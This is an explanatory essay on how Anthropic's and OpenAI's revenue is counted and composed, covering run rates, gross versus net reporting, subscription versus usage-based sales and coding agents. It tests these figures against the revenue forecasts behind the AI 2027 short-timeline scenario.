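# What AI companies earn their money from, compared with what short-timeline scenarios predicted

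## How AI revenue is counted and why its composition might matter

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell access to AI. Some customers use it as a chat assistant, and others use agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Both companies' sales have grown very fast, and forecasters have treated that growth as evidence about how soon AI will be able to do most human work. The composition of the revenue, meaning the products, customers and uses it comes from, also bears on that question.

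A short-timeline scenario is a forecast in which AI able to automate most intellectual work, including AI research, arrives within a few years. The best-known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In these scenarios, AI companies soon earn most of their money from agents that do people's jobs, and agents also take over more and more of the companies' own research and engineering. Research automation determines how fast AI improves, because each generation of models helps to build the next and progress depends less on how many skilled people a laboratory can hire. Revenue matters because it pays for the computers, and because a customer who keeps paying for an agent has presumably found that it works.

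Total revenue is a blunt instrument for judging such a forecast. A hundred million people paying $20 a month for a chat assistant would bring in $24 billion a year, and none of that would require a model that can do anyone's job. The same $24 billion from firms that hand whole pieces of work to agents would mean something else, since those firms can compare the price with a wage. Coding has a special place here because so much of AI research consists of writing and running software, so an agent that sells well to programmers is close to the tool that the scenarios need inside the laboratory. Anthropic makes the connection itself, on the reading of the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*: the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. (An S-1 is the registration statement that a company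 files in the United States before it sells shares to the public.)

The revenue mix, meaning the share of revenue from each product, kind of customer or way of charging, is at best indirect evidence of how capable AI is or how much it is changing the economy. Revenue depends on what a laboratory chooses to release, and a laboratory could keep its strongest systems for its own research. Revenue also depends on price. If several companies sell equally good agents, competition may push the price of a day's work far below the wage it replaces, and a large change in the economy would then produce only modest revenue.

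### How companies sell access to a model

Individuals can pay a fixed monthly fee for a subscription, such as Claude Pro or the more expensive Claude Max. Organisations can buy seats, which are subscriptions for their staff. Anthropic sells these as Team and Enterprise plans. It combines revenue from individual plans and seats into one figure, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 points out in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*.

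Developers, by contrast, mostly connect their own software to the model through an API, an interface for calling it, and pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent that reads a body of code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again uses far more tokens than a chat answer, so metered revenue can rise steeply even if the number of customers doesn't change. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interviewee named Rolfes describes this pattern at Anthropic, with more customers running more agents through more steps, and expects the company to drop subscriptions eventually.

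Customers can also buy the same models through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power and resell other companies' software. The cloud provider collects the money and keeps a cut. Advertising is the remaining possible source of revenue, and the only one where someone other than the user or their employer pays. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never sold an advertisement and that its filing contains no plan to. Its free users bring in no direct revenue, and Anthropic books the computing they use as a sales and marketing cost.

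### Recognised revenue and run rate

Recognised revenue is the money a company has earned in a stated period under accounting rules. Run rate, also called annualised revenue or ARR, is recent revenue scaled up to a year. The simplest version multiplies one month's sales by twelve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, both companies have multiplied four weeks' revenue by thirteen, except that Anthropic has counted monthly subscriptions separately and multiplied those by twelve.

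For a company with steady sales, the two measures nearly agree. For Anthropic in the summer of 2026, they were far apart. Rijo's figures from the S-1 put its 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion, of which $1.163 billion came in the first half, leaving $3.422 billion for the second. Adding the $16.286 billion from the first half of 2026 gives about $19.7 billion for the twelve months to June. Yet the run rate passed $65 billion in July, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, published by KSL. That is more than three times the revenue of the preceding twelve months, but both figures can be right because most of the growth came late in that period. Even the April-to-June quarter's $11.555 billion annualizes to only about $46 billion, less than the July run rate, because sales were still rising from month to month.

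A run rate therefore accurately forecasts the next year only if sales stay flat. The July figure held up for at least a few months. Anthropic recognised $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Four such quarters would total about $68 billion. But metered customers can leave faster than a software company's subscribers usually do, and most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time.

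The choice of measure also changes each product's apparent share of revenue. Suppose a coding agent did not exist a year ago and now brings in half of a company's monthly sales. It makes up half of the run rate but a smaller share of recognised revenue over the last twelve months. Someone arguing that agents have taken over therefore has reason to prefer the run rate, so it is fair to ask which measure any percentage uses.

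### Gross and net reporting

Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud marketplace and the cloud provider keeps $16. Under gross reporting, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as an expense, whereas under net reporting it would count only $84 as revenue.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cloud provider's cut, as an expense | $16 | $0 |
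| Left for Anthropic before its other costs | $84 | $84 |

Anthropic uses the gross method. The choice doesn't affect profit, and American accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company is the principal in the sale and which is the agent, or go-between. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says the test depends on who controls the customer relationship and who must deliver the product. She adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. Anthropic regards itself as the principal because it sets the price and provides the service.

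The $16 comes from a Reuters analysis and applies only to sales through Amazon's and Google's marketplaces. According to 龙's Chinese-language account of the analysis in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, the two companies sold about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's models in 2025 and kept an estimated $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar. Those sales made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue, so the cut was under 8 cents per dollar of total revenue. This is consistent with what a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios, that switching to net reporting would reduce the company's revenue by 6 to 10%. OpenAI has complained to investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions. On a run rate of $65 billion, 6 to 10% is roughly $4 billion to $6.5 billion, so the complaint is literally correct, though the effect is small relative to the total.

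The method matters far more for OpenAI, because it has kept a much smaller share of some sales. When a customer bought a dollar's worth of tokens through a cloud partner, OpenAI counted only its 20-cent share as revenue, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*. Anthropic would have recorded the full dollar. In April 2026, Albergotti's source put the resulting difference at up to $8 billion a year. OpenAI and Microsoft have since revised their deal, and The Information reported that Microsoft no longer has to pass on that 20% from its own sales of OpenAI's models, so the same percentage can't be assumed for later figures.

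By September the difference had grown to about $20 billion. On 29 September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the Financial Times reported that the company had given investors a figure of almost $50 billion for the same month. The two figures differ because OpenAI had "grossed up" the higher one to give investors a number they could compare with Anthropic's, according to people who knew of the exercise and spoke to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Bloomberg then reported that OpenAI expects a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, which Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, compares with the nearly $50 billion for September. The $50 billion is also a run rate, and is higher than the revenue OpenAI recognised in the third quarter,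 which was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualised.

The extra $20 billion changes the composition of revenue because cloud marketplaces sell mainly to organisations. At the $50 billion level, OpenAI earned about half of its revenue from consumers and half from businesses, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) relays from Bloomberg. If all of the extra $20 billion is counted as business revenue, consumers still account for $25 billion and businesses now account for $45 billion, or 64% of the total. This rough calculation shows how a company's revenue could go from evenly balanced to mostly business without any increase in the number of tokens it sells.

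### Sorting the same purchase

Accounts can sort a sale by way of charging (subscription or metered use), by customer (individual or organisation), or by the work that the model does. Take a software engineer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find and repair a fault in a program. The engineer might pay for a personal subscription. The employer might pay for metered use. Or the engineer might work in a code editor from another company, which charges its own fee and buys access to Claude by the token; the agent would then be the editor's own, running on the same model. Anthropic's revenue from the repair would look like this:

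| How the engineer gets the agent | By way of charging | By customer | By work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal subscription | Subscription | Individual | Coding |
| Employer's metered account | Usage-based | Business | Coding |
| Another company's editor | Usage-based | Business (the editor's maker) | Coding |

Only the last column stays the same. A personal subscription that someone uses all day for paid work is counted with the subscriptions of people who ask for recipes. When the engineer works through the editor, Anthropic's customer is the software company that makes it, and the engineer does not appear in Anthropic's accounts. That company also records the engineer's fee as its own revenue, so adding the two companies' sales together counts some of the money twice.

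AI companies report revenue by how they charge and by type of customer. Anthropic separates usage-based revenue from subscription revenue in its S-1, and OpenAI separates business from consumer revenue in its figures for investors. The short-timeline scenarios are about how much revenue comes from agents that do a job, and which job they do. Usage-based charges brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Morningstar also puts the share from enterprise customers at roughly 80%. These percentages cover different sales, since subscriptions that companies buy for their staff count as enterprise revenue but not as usage-based revenue. Neither percentage is the share that comes from agents or from coding.

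Even a perfect breakdown of revenue by type of work would be somewhat ambiguous. "Coding" includes both a tool that completes the line a programmer is typing and an agent that works overnight on its own. The scenarios depend on such agents, but a customer may well pay for both on one bill.

### When an observation counts as a signature

Suppose that someone did establish the mix by work done, and that it matched a short-timeline scenario. How much that should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the same mix would have been in a world where progress is slow. A likelihood ratio expresses the comparison:

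$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid \text{near})}{P(E \mid \text{far})}$$

Here *E* is the observation, "near" is the hypothesis that transformative AI (AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrives within a few years, and "far" is the hypothesis that it takes much longer. The top line is the probability of *E* if "near" is true, and the bottom line is the probability of *E* if "far" is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds between the hypotheses unchanged, while a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of "near" by ten, so somebody who began at one to five would end at two to one.

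A signature, in this sense, is an observation whose ratio is well above 1. A correct prediction is not a signature, even if it looks impressive in hindsight, when people who expect slow progress would have predicted the same thing with nearly the same confidence, because the ratio is then close to 1.

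## The revenue forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires a definite prediction, and most short-timeline scenarios are vague about who will pay AI companies and for what. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is more specific than most. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company invented to avoid singling out a real one, and two companion documents forecast the company's revenue. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects it year by year, and FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* breaks it down by product. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of the scenario, used OpenAI as the model for OpenBrain.

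### A company that triples its sales every year

Dean began with OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024 and assumed that growth would slow gradually from there.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1B | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Cost of computing power | $1.8B | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |

Even after growth slows, forecast sales more than triple each year. Two annual totals are too few to establish a trend, so the forecast depends on Dean's argument that agents will attract subscribers who pay high prices for products such as "drop in remote workers", agents that a firm could put to work much as it would a new employee who works from home. Dean also warns that the revenue figures depend far more on the scenario's rapid gains in capability than the estimates of chip production do.

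The documents give somewhat different figures. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue for 2026, while Dean's table has $45 billion, and elsewhere Dean has the leading company reaching a run rate of $50 billion by the end of that year. A company whose run rate triples during a year in which it takes in $45 billion would end the year at a run rate of about $74 billion. These differences matter little for a forecast this speculative, but they mean that nobody should score it to the nearest $10 billion.

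### The route to $100 billion

In the scenario, OpenBrain needs a great deal of money to run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers and their experiments throughout 2027. FutureSearch examined whether a company could earn enough to pay for this. It estimated OpenAI's revenue run rate at $7 billion in early 2025, set a target of $100 billion for mid-2027, and looked for products that could make up the difference.

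Part of the case for the total is historical. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), a longer forecast from May of that year, lists how long earlier firms took to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. Microsoft took 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, 6. The record time has fallen by roughly 40% per decade, and OpenAI would continue the trend if it grew by the same amount in the four years from 2023 to 2027. This makes the target more plausible. But the list includes only firms that reached $100 billion, and most companies that reach $1 billion never do. The trend is therefore better evidence that some company would soon grow this fast than that OpenAI would.

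The rest of the case is the breakdown itself. The shares in this table follow from FutureSearch's dollar figures:

| Source | Early 2025 | Share | Mid-2027 | Share | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | $3.8B | 58% | $14.5B | 15% | 3.8× |
| Enterprise | $2.3B | 35% | $17.4B | 18% | 7.6× |
| Agents | $0.5B | 8% | $62.6B | 66% | 125× |
| Sum of the lines | $6.6B | | $94.5B | | 14.3× |

"Consumer" covers personal ChatGPT subscriptions. "Enterprise" covers software that helps people do their own jobs, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. "Agents" covers AI that does an entire job, or a major part of one, with minimal oversight. The difference between enterprise and agent revenue therefore depends on how much supervision the software needs, which company accounts don't usually record.

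FutureSearch gives the 2027 total as $99 billion, but its three revenue lines add up to $94.5 billion. The 2025 lines also fall $0.4 billion short of the $7 billion run rate. An omitted line for API sales might explain both gaps, since FutureSearch elsewhere puts OpenAI's API revenue at about $0.5 billion a year in mid-2024 and $5 billion in mid-2027. Agents make up most of the 2027 forecast with either total, at 66% of $94.5 billion or 63% of $99 billion.

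Without agents, OpenAI's revenue would still grow from $6.1 billion to $31.9 billion in a little over two years. That would be unusually fast in any other industry, but it is only about a third of what the scenario requires. FutureSearch concluded that OpenAI could reach $100 billion by mid-2027 only with a huge new business in agents.

### Five kinds of agent, and their prices

FutureSearch divides the agent business by the kind of worker whose job the software would do:

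- Assistants schedule meetings, handle messages and coordinate activities. FutureSearch also puts OpenAI's Deep Research in this group, a tool that searches the web and writes a report.
- Customer service agents answer routine enquiries, troubleshoot and take on some of the harder problems.
- Knowledge workers do the work of analysts and consultants, such as synthesising data and writing reports.
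- Software engineers write, debug and maintain programs.
- R&D researchers carry out research and development, including research on AI.

Assistants need a person to oversee them. FutureSearch treats the other four kinds as replacement workers and expects them to sell at much higher prices. The prices it had to go on in early 2025 were partly real and partly reports of what OpenAI was planning. ChatGPT Pro, the subscription that included Deep Research, cost $200 a month. Low-end agents might cost as much as $2,000 a month and agents for software development $10,000, and OpenAI had talked about charging $20,000 for "PhD-level research". A simple calculation shows how much depends on these prices. If every customer paid the same amount, agent revenue of $62.6 billion a year would require the following numbers:

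| Price per month | Product | Price per year | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Assistants | $2,400 | 26 million |
| $2,000 | Low-end agents | $24,000 | 2.6 million |
| $10,000 | Software development agents | $120,000 | 520,000 |
| $20,000 | Research agents | $240,000 | 260,000 |

ChatGPT Pro had at least 125,000 subscribers at the time, and matching the forecast agent revenue with assistants alone would have required about 200 times as many. At $10,000 a month, the same revenue needs only half a million customers, so the forecast relies on firms accepting a price that is roughly an engineer's salary. SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, seemed interested. It reportedly planned to spend $3 billion on OpenAI's agents and other products, which would be about 5% of the forecast agent revenue if it all went on agents in one year.

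FutureSearch thought such prices were possible because a firm could pay a good part of a worker's salary for an agent and still save money. It also noted that the world spends trillions of dollars a year on knowledge work, and that better models would be able to do more of it. Both arguments concern what an agent is worth to the buyer, but competition could push the price well below that.

FutureSearch worried about competition in the API market, where prices were falling fast, customers could easily switch to another provider, and a few large customers accounted for much of the business. It therefore rejected API sales as a fourth source of growth, even though OpenAI's API traffic rose from 200 million to 1.4 billion tokens per minute during 2024. FutureSearch expected subscriptions and agents to outgrow the API, and modelled API revenue as a fixed percentage of the total.

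These two judgements are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI charges $10,000 a month for a software engineering agent, another firm can build one on a rival's API and charge slightly more than the tokens cost. Competition that lowers the price of tokens should therefore lower the price of agents too. Separating agent revenue from API revenue also assumes that customers will buy finished agents from the company that trained the model. Many might instead build their own or buy from a software company that does, and OpenAI would then receive its share of spending on agents as API revenue. In that case, the breakdown would put the revenue in the wrong category, even if it correctly predicted the work agents would do.

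### How likely FutureSearch thought this was

The breakdown describes a path to a chosen target, and FutureSearch did not consider the path likely. Its median forecast for OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 was $39 billion, with an 80% confidence interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. A run rate of $99 billion is well above that interval, which means that FutureSearch gave it a probability of less than 10%.

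The median forecast also has a very different revenue mix. FutureSearch gives figures for enterprise, agents and the API, and the consumer figure below is the rest of the $39 billion.

| Source | Path to $100B | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | $14.5B | about $21B |
| Enterprise | $17.4B | $9B |
| Agents | $62.6B | $3.7B |
| API and other | no line | $5B |
| Total | $94.5B | $39B |

In the median forecast, OpenAI still mainly sells chat subscriptions, and agents bring in less than a tenth of its revenue. Most of the agent revenue comes from 1.1 million people who pay $200 a month for assistants. The forecast also includes a few early agents for customer service and knowledge work, but no AI software engineers or R&D researchers. FutureSearch expected fully autonomous agents to sell in large numbers only if nearly everything went right.

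The agent revenue figures differ by $59 billion, more than the difference between the two totals. In FutureSearch's numbers, then, agent revenue is what distinguishes a very fast world from an ordinary one. For anyone who shared its views in May 2025, $60 billion of agent sales by mid-2027 would have been a sign of a world like the scenario's. The same sales should have been weaker evidence for someone who expected useful but unremarkable coding tools to sell very well.

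### What OpenBrain sells, and when

*AI 2027* itself contains little about prices. In its account of mid-2025, agents are unreliable, and the best ones cost "hundreds of dollars a month". Ordinary people see advertisements for personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few use them regularly. Many companies, however, find ways to fit agents into their work despite the mistakes, and coding and research agents begin to change their professions out of public view.

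OpenBrain then releases Agent-1 in early 2026. AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management, and people use it to automate the routine parts of their jobs. Agent-1-mini follows late in the year and is easier to adapt to particular uses and ten times cheaper. By this point the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and the US Department of Defense is buying more from OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and R&D. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still better than the company's typical employee. Customers use it for remote work and for leisure, including video games. Dean adds that institutions might pay high prices for early access to sensitive products, such as agents for cyber defence.

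FutureSearch's breakdown for June 2027 does not fit well with the order of these releases. OpenBrain has not yet released Agent-2 or Agent-3 by then, so customers are still using the Agent-1 generation, and Agent-1 is bad at long tasks, even simple ones, when it is released. Yet the breakdown requires agents to bring in $62.6 billion a year, mostly as replacement workers who need little supervision. OpenBrain keeps improving its models after release, so this isn't a contradiction, but the breakdown would fit the story better a few months later, when firms can buy Agent-3-mini.

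The annual totals also imply that growth speeds up sharply in the second half of 2027, when the cheap remote worker goes on sale. If a company's run rate is $99 billion in the middle of a year and its sales triple over twelve months at a steady pace, it earns about $104 billion in that year. Dean's total for 2027 is $140 billion.

### Selling agents and automating research

People who discuss the scenario often conflate the claim that agents would dominate AI companies' sales with the claim that automating AI research would drive progress.

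The plot of *AI 2027* depends almost entirely on research automation. OpenBrain designs Agent-1 to be good at AI research, and by early 2026 the company is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. It keeps Agent-2 for its own use, and over time it devotes a growing share of its computing power to research instead of customers. Sales of agents matter mainly because they help pay for the computers and reassure investors. Agent-3 would be just as good at research if OpenBrain had earned the same money from something else.

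Either claim could be true without the other. A company could earn tens of billions of dollars from customer service agents that never design an experiment, or it could automate much of its research while funding itself with chat subscriptions and investors' money. Of the five kinds of agent, only the software engineering and R&D research agents do anything close to the work that the scenario needs inside the laboratory, and FutureSearch suggests that the research agents may matter most. But a company with an automated AI researcher would have a strong reason not to sell it, because its rivals would be among the first customers, so success in automating research might itself keep sales of research agents small.

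Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, shows how loosely the two claims are connected. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, found it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027, and the essay did a lot to popularise the idea of the drop-in remote worker. Its revenue example is much more ordinary. About 350 million people have paid Microsoft Office subscriptions, and Aschenbrenner asks whether a third of them might pay $100 a month for an AI add-on. The average worker would only have to gain a few hours of productivity a month to make it worthwhile.

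The sum comes to $140 billion a year, the same as Dean's figure for 2027. No jobs disappear in this version, and all the money would go in the enterprise row of FutureSearch's table. Aschenbrenner therefore reached $140 billion through a workplace subscription, while FutureSearch reached a similar figure through agents that replace workers. If the add-on had turned out to be the main source of revenue, FutureSearch would have been wrong about how revenue would grow, but Aschenbrenner's timeline for research automation would not have been affected.

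### The dispute over the breakdown

*Comments on “AI 2027”*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, attacks the revenue forecast most directly. Its simplest objection is that $140 billion in 2027 was far more than OpenAI itself expected. The company was then forecasting about $125 billion for 2029, and companies raising money don't usually underestimate their prospects.

This objection is weaker now than when it was made. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive hinted that revenue could reach $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). Three months later the company was projecting more than $280 billion for 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). The $100 billion figure is still below the scenario's $140 billion, but a company forecast that changes this much in a year was never a reliable standard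 for judging other forecasts.

A second criticism is that FutureSearch overestimated the number of people paying for ChatGPT in April 2025. It estimated 27 million, while the critic puts the actual number at 20 million. FutureSearch had justified its expectations partly by the rapid growth in unpaid users over the winter, but web traffic had since declined. Cutting forecast consumer revenue in the same proportion removes less than $4 billion from a total of $94.5 billion. The error raises more concern about the rest of the method, because FutureSearch had better data on consumer subscriptions than on anything else in the forecast.

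FutureSearch's record on such estimates is mixed. In a review of its earlier work, *OpenAI's Financials*, the company found that its 2024 estimate of 7.7 million ChatGPT Plus subscribers had been accurate. Its estimate of API revenue, about $500 million a year, had been much more accurate than the $1 billion reported in the press. But it had estimated that ChatGPT Teams, a plan for businesses, had 900,000 subscribers, when the real number was probably about 100,000. This was the worst error, and business products like Teams provide most of the revenue in the 2027 forecast.

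The critic also argues that FutureSearch implicitly gave OpenAI a near-monopoly on agents, as if agents would sell the way ChatGPT had. Large organisations choose software differently from individuals, and OpenAI had no significant technical lead. FutureSearch's May report supports this objection. Menlo Ventures, which the report quotes, estimated that code assistants made up 51% of companies' uses of generative AI in 2024. Anthropic was taking that market from OpenAI. The critic also doubts whether customers could trust agents that act on their own, because developers may not be able to make them behave as intended.

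One of the scenario's authors replied in the discussion that followed that the forecast was for OpenBrain, which stands for whichever company is leading, and not for OpenAI in particular. The scenario also describes the single most likely course of events, not a median, so the author thought the forecast should be judged by whether $140 billion is plausible once agents are as capable as the story makes them. If they are, the author thought the figure might even be conservative. The author considered the details of the breakdown much less important than a simpler argument, that with agents that good, a believable monthly price multiplied by a believable number of subscribers could very plausibly reach $100 billion. The author added that OpenBrain didn't need a monopoly, since its technical lead would win it a large share of the market.

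The critic had already assumed the scenario's capabilities and was not persuaded. FutureSearch had overstated growth in the only period anyone could check, which the critic saw as a reason to expect it to overstate growth elsewhere. The critic also doubted that a technical lead would turn into sales so quickly. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and a large organisation can take longer than that to sign a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The people who sign often won't use the software themselves, so they don't always choose the best product.

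The objection about slow contracts is a good one for replacement workers at $10,000 a month, which a firm would presumably want to try out and negotiate over. It is weaker for metered use, because a team can start with a small bill and let it grow without anyone approving a large purchase first. The critic and FutureSearch both pictured agents as a product sold at a fixed price, and how fast agent revenue can grow depends a good deal on whether firms buy them that way.

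### What the forecast can still be tested on

If the exact breakdown doesn't matter, the forecast can still be wrong about total revenue, but not about the particular mix of assistants, customer service agents and software engineers. After OpenAI's third quarter of 2026, FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be* gave a median of about $95 billion for the end of June 2027, with an 80% interval from $64 billion to $144.5 billion. That median is almost exactly the sum of the lines in the 2025 breakdown, which FutureSearch had then thought very unlikely. The median includes only OpenAI's own share of sales made through partners. The total is also easier to reach because OpenBrain stands for whichever company leads.

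But a correct total would be little evidence of how the company got there, since Aschenbrenner reached a similar sum with an office add-on. A better test is how the total splits into price and number of subscribers, and the author's reply relies on this split. Revenue of $100 billion a year could come from 42 million people who each pay $200 a month, or from 830,000 customers who each pay $10,000 a month. In the first case many people are buying expensive software, while in the second firms are paying for agents as they would for staff. The test works whatever the product is called and however it is charged for, because a firm's token bill can also be compared with the wages of the people who would otherwise have done the work.

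The reply also turns the forecast into a conditional claim that revenue will reach this scale if agents become as reliable as those in the scenario. Testing this claim requires a measure of reliability other than revenue. Reliable agents that earned little would count against it. If agents earned a lot but still needed constant supervision, the claim would remain untested, and sales would be a poor guide to what the agents can do.

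Assessing research automation requires evidence other than revenue. In the scenario, OpenBrain does not sell its best AI researchers, so an outsider who looked only at its sales in the spring of 2027 would see customers paying for Agent-1 and could not tell that Agent-3 existed.

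## Anthropic's revenue and the part that comes from coding

Anthropic is the obvious company to examine for the kind of business FutureSearch described, because it sells a well-known coding agent and had to disclose its finances to sell shares. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and an amendment a week later added third-quarter results. Neither document gives coding's share of revenue, so it has to be estimated.

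### Growth by quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, to $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is more than ninefold growth in 2024 and almost twelvefold growth in 2025. The quarterly figures come from the S-1 and from the amendment, which Rijo describes. Those for the first and last quarters of 2025 are calculated by subtraction.

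| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.376B | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.787B | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382B | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.040B | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731B | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555B | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956B | 47% |

Press coverage of the amendment focused on the last two rows. Quarterly growth fell by two-thirds, to 47%, and the company added less revenue in the third quarter ($5.4 billion) than in the second ($6.8 billion). But 47% is almost exactly the growth rate of late 2025, so the first half of 2026 looks more like the exception. Four quarters in a row at 47% would multiply revenue by 4.6, while Dean's forecast for the leading company requires revenue to only a little more than triple in a year.

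Part of the slowdown came from lower prices. Anthropic told investors that contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding that money back raises the quarter's growth only to 52%, so most of the slowdown has some other cause.

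Mowshowitz mainly blames the models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus in a row, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and there were problems over data retention with Claude Fable. Some people also think customers use less AI in the summer. Sacra, a firm that publishes research on technology companies, says many businesses use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work from one to the other when a new release does a task better. This fits the explanation based on model quality.

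Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Sacra's estimate of the run rate doesn't show that yet. It rose 23% in about three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Anthropic had warned investors not to expect growth to continue at comparable rates, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

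### Metered use and subscriptions

华尔街见闻 reports Anthropic's usage-based and subscription revenue for 2025 and the first half of 2026. Sacra reports $26.3 billion in usage-based revenue and $6.9 billion in subscription revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the first-half figures from Sacra's gives the third-quarter revenue.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
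| Usage-based | $3.796B (83%) | $13.064B (80%) | about $13.2B (78%) |
| Subscription | $0.789B (17%) | $3.222B (20%) | about $3.7B (22%) |

Usage-based revenue in the third quarter alone slightly exceeded that of the whole first half. Subscriptions grew faster still, and their share of revenue rose from 17% to 22%. This goes against the prediction by Rolfes, the Morningstar interviewee, that Anthropic would abandon subscriptions in favour of metering. It also suggests that agents can do more work without raising the usage-based share.

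Customers pay for Claude Code through both subscriptions and usage charges. Individuals pay $20 a month for Pro and $100 or $200 for Max. These plans include a limited amount of Claude Code use, so an engineer who stays within the limit adds only to subscription revenue. On the self-service Enterprise plan, the employer pays at least $20 a month for each seat, plus API rates for whatever the employee uses. If the same engineer has a $20 seat and uses $500 worth of tokens in a month, $20 counts as subscription revenue and $500 as usage revenue, so 96% of the bill is usage-based.

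People also move between these arrangements. Anthropic told investors that Claude has spread largely through software developers and other professionals who start using it on their own and then persuade their employers to adopt it. When an engineer makes that move, Anthropic loses a subscription but earns more from the employer than the subscription brought in. Subscription revenue keeps growing only because new subscribers more than replace those who leave.

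It's unclear who the new subscribers are. Some are probably programmers on Max. Others are ordinary consumers. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a Super Bowl advertising campaign brought in many people who had never used it, according to PPC Land, the marketing news site Rijo writes for. Anthropic doesn't publish its number of paying subscribers, so outsiders can't calculate the average price they pay, which would at least show whether they are many people paying $20 or fewer people paying $200.

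Usage-based revenue is just as much a mix of coding and other work. It comes from Claude Code on company accounts and from the tokens that other companies buy for their coding tools. It also comes from uses such as a retailer's customer service bot, an insurer's processing of a million claim forms and, if the employer has an Enterprise plan, an office worker's questions about a spreadsheet.

Price changes can also move revenue without any change in the amount of work. The software developer Willison reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that both companies released models at higher API prices in April, and that both had taken steps to hold enterprise customers to those prices instead of the steep discounts they used to get. Some of the 144% growth in the second quarter therefore probably came from customers paying more for the same tokens. Willison thinks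 the companies felt able to charge more because they had at last found products that businesses badly want: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the general-purpose agents that grew out of them.

### Marketplaces and large customers

The three cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from about 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. The 48% is about $7.8 billion. If all of that was billed by usage, the marketplaces supplied 60% of Anthropic's usage-based revenue in that half-year.

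Anthropic evidently counts the firms that buy through cloud marketplaces as its customers, not the cloud providers themselves. Three marketplaces account for 48% of revenue, so at least one must account for 16% or more, yet no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This makes the concentration figures more informative, because they refer to buyers who use Claude or build it into something.

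The five largest of these buyers supplied about 25% of revenue over the nine months, or roughly $8.3 billion, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Sacra puts their share of third-quarter revenue at 21%, which implies about 29% in the first half. Anthropic is therefore becoming less dependent on its biggest accounts.

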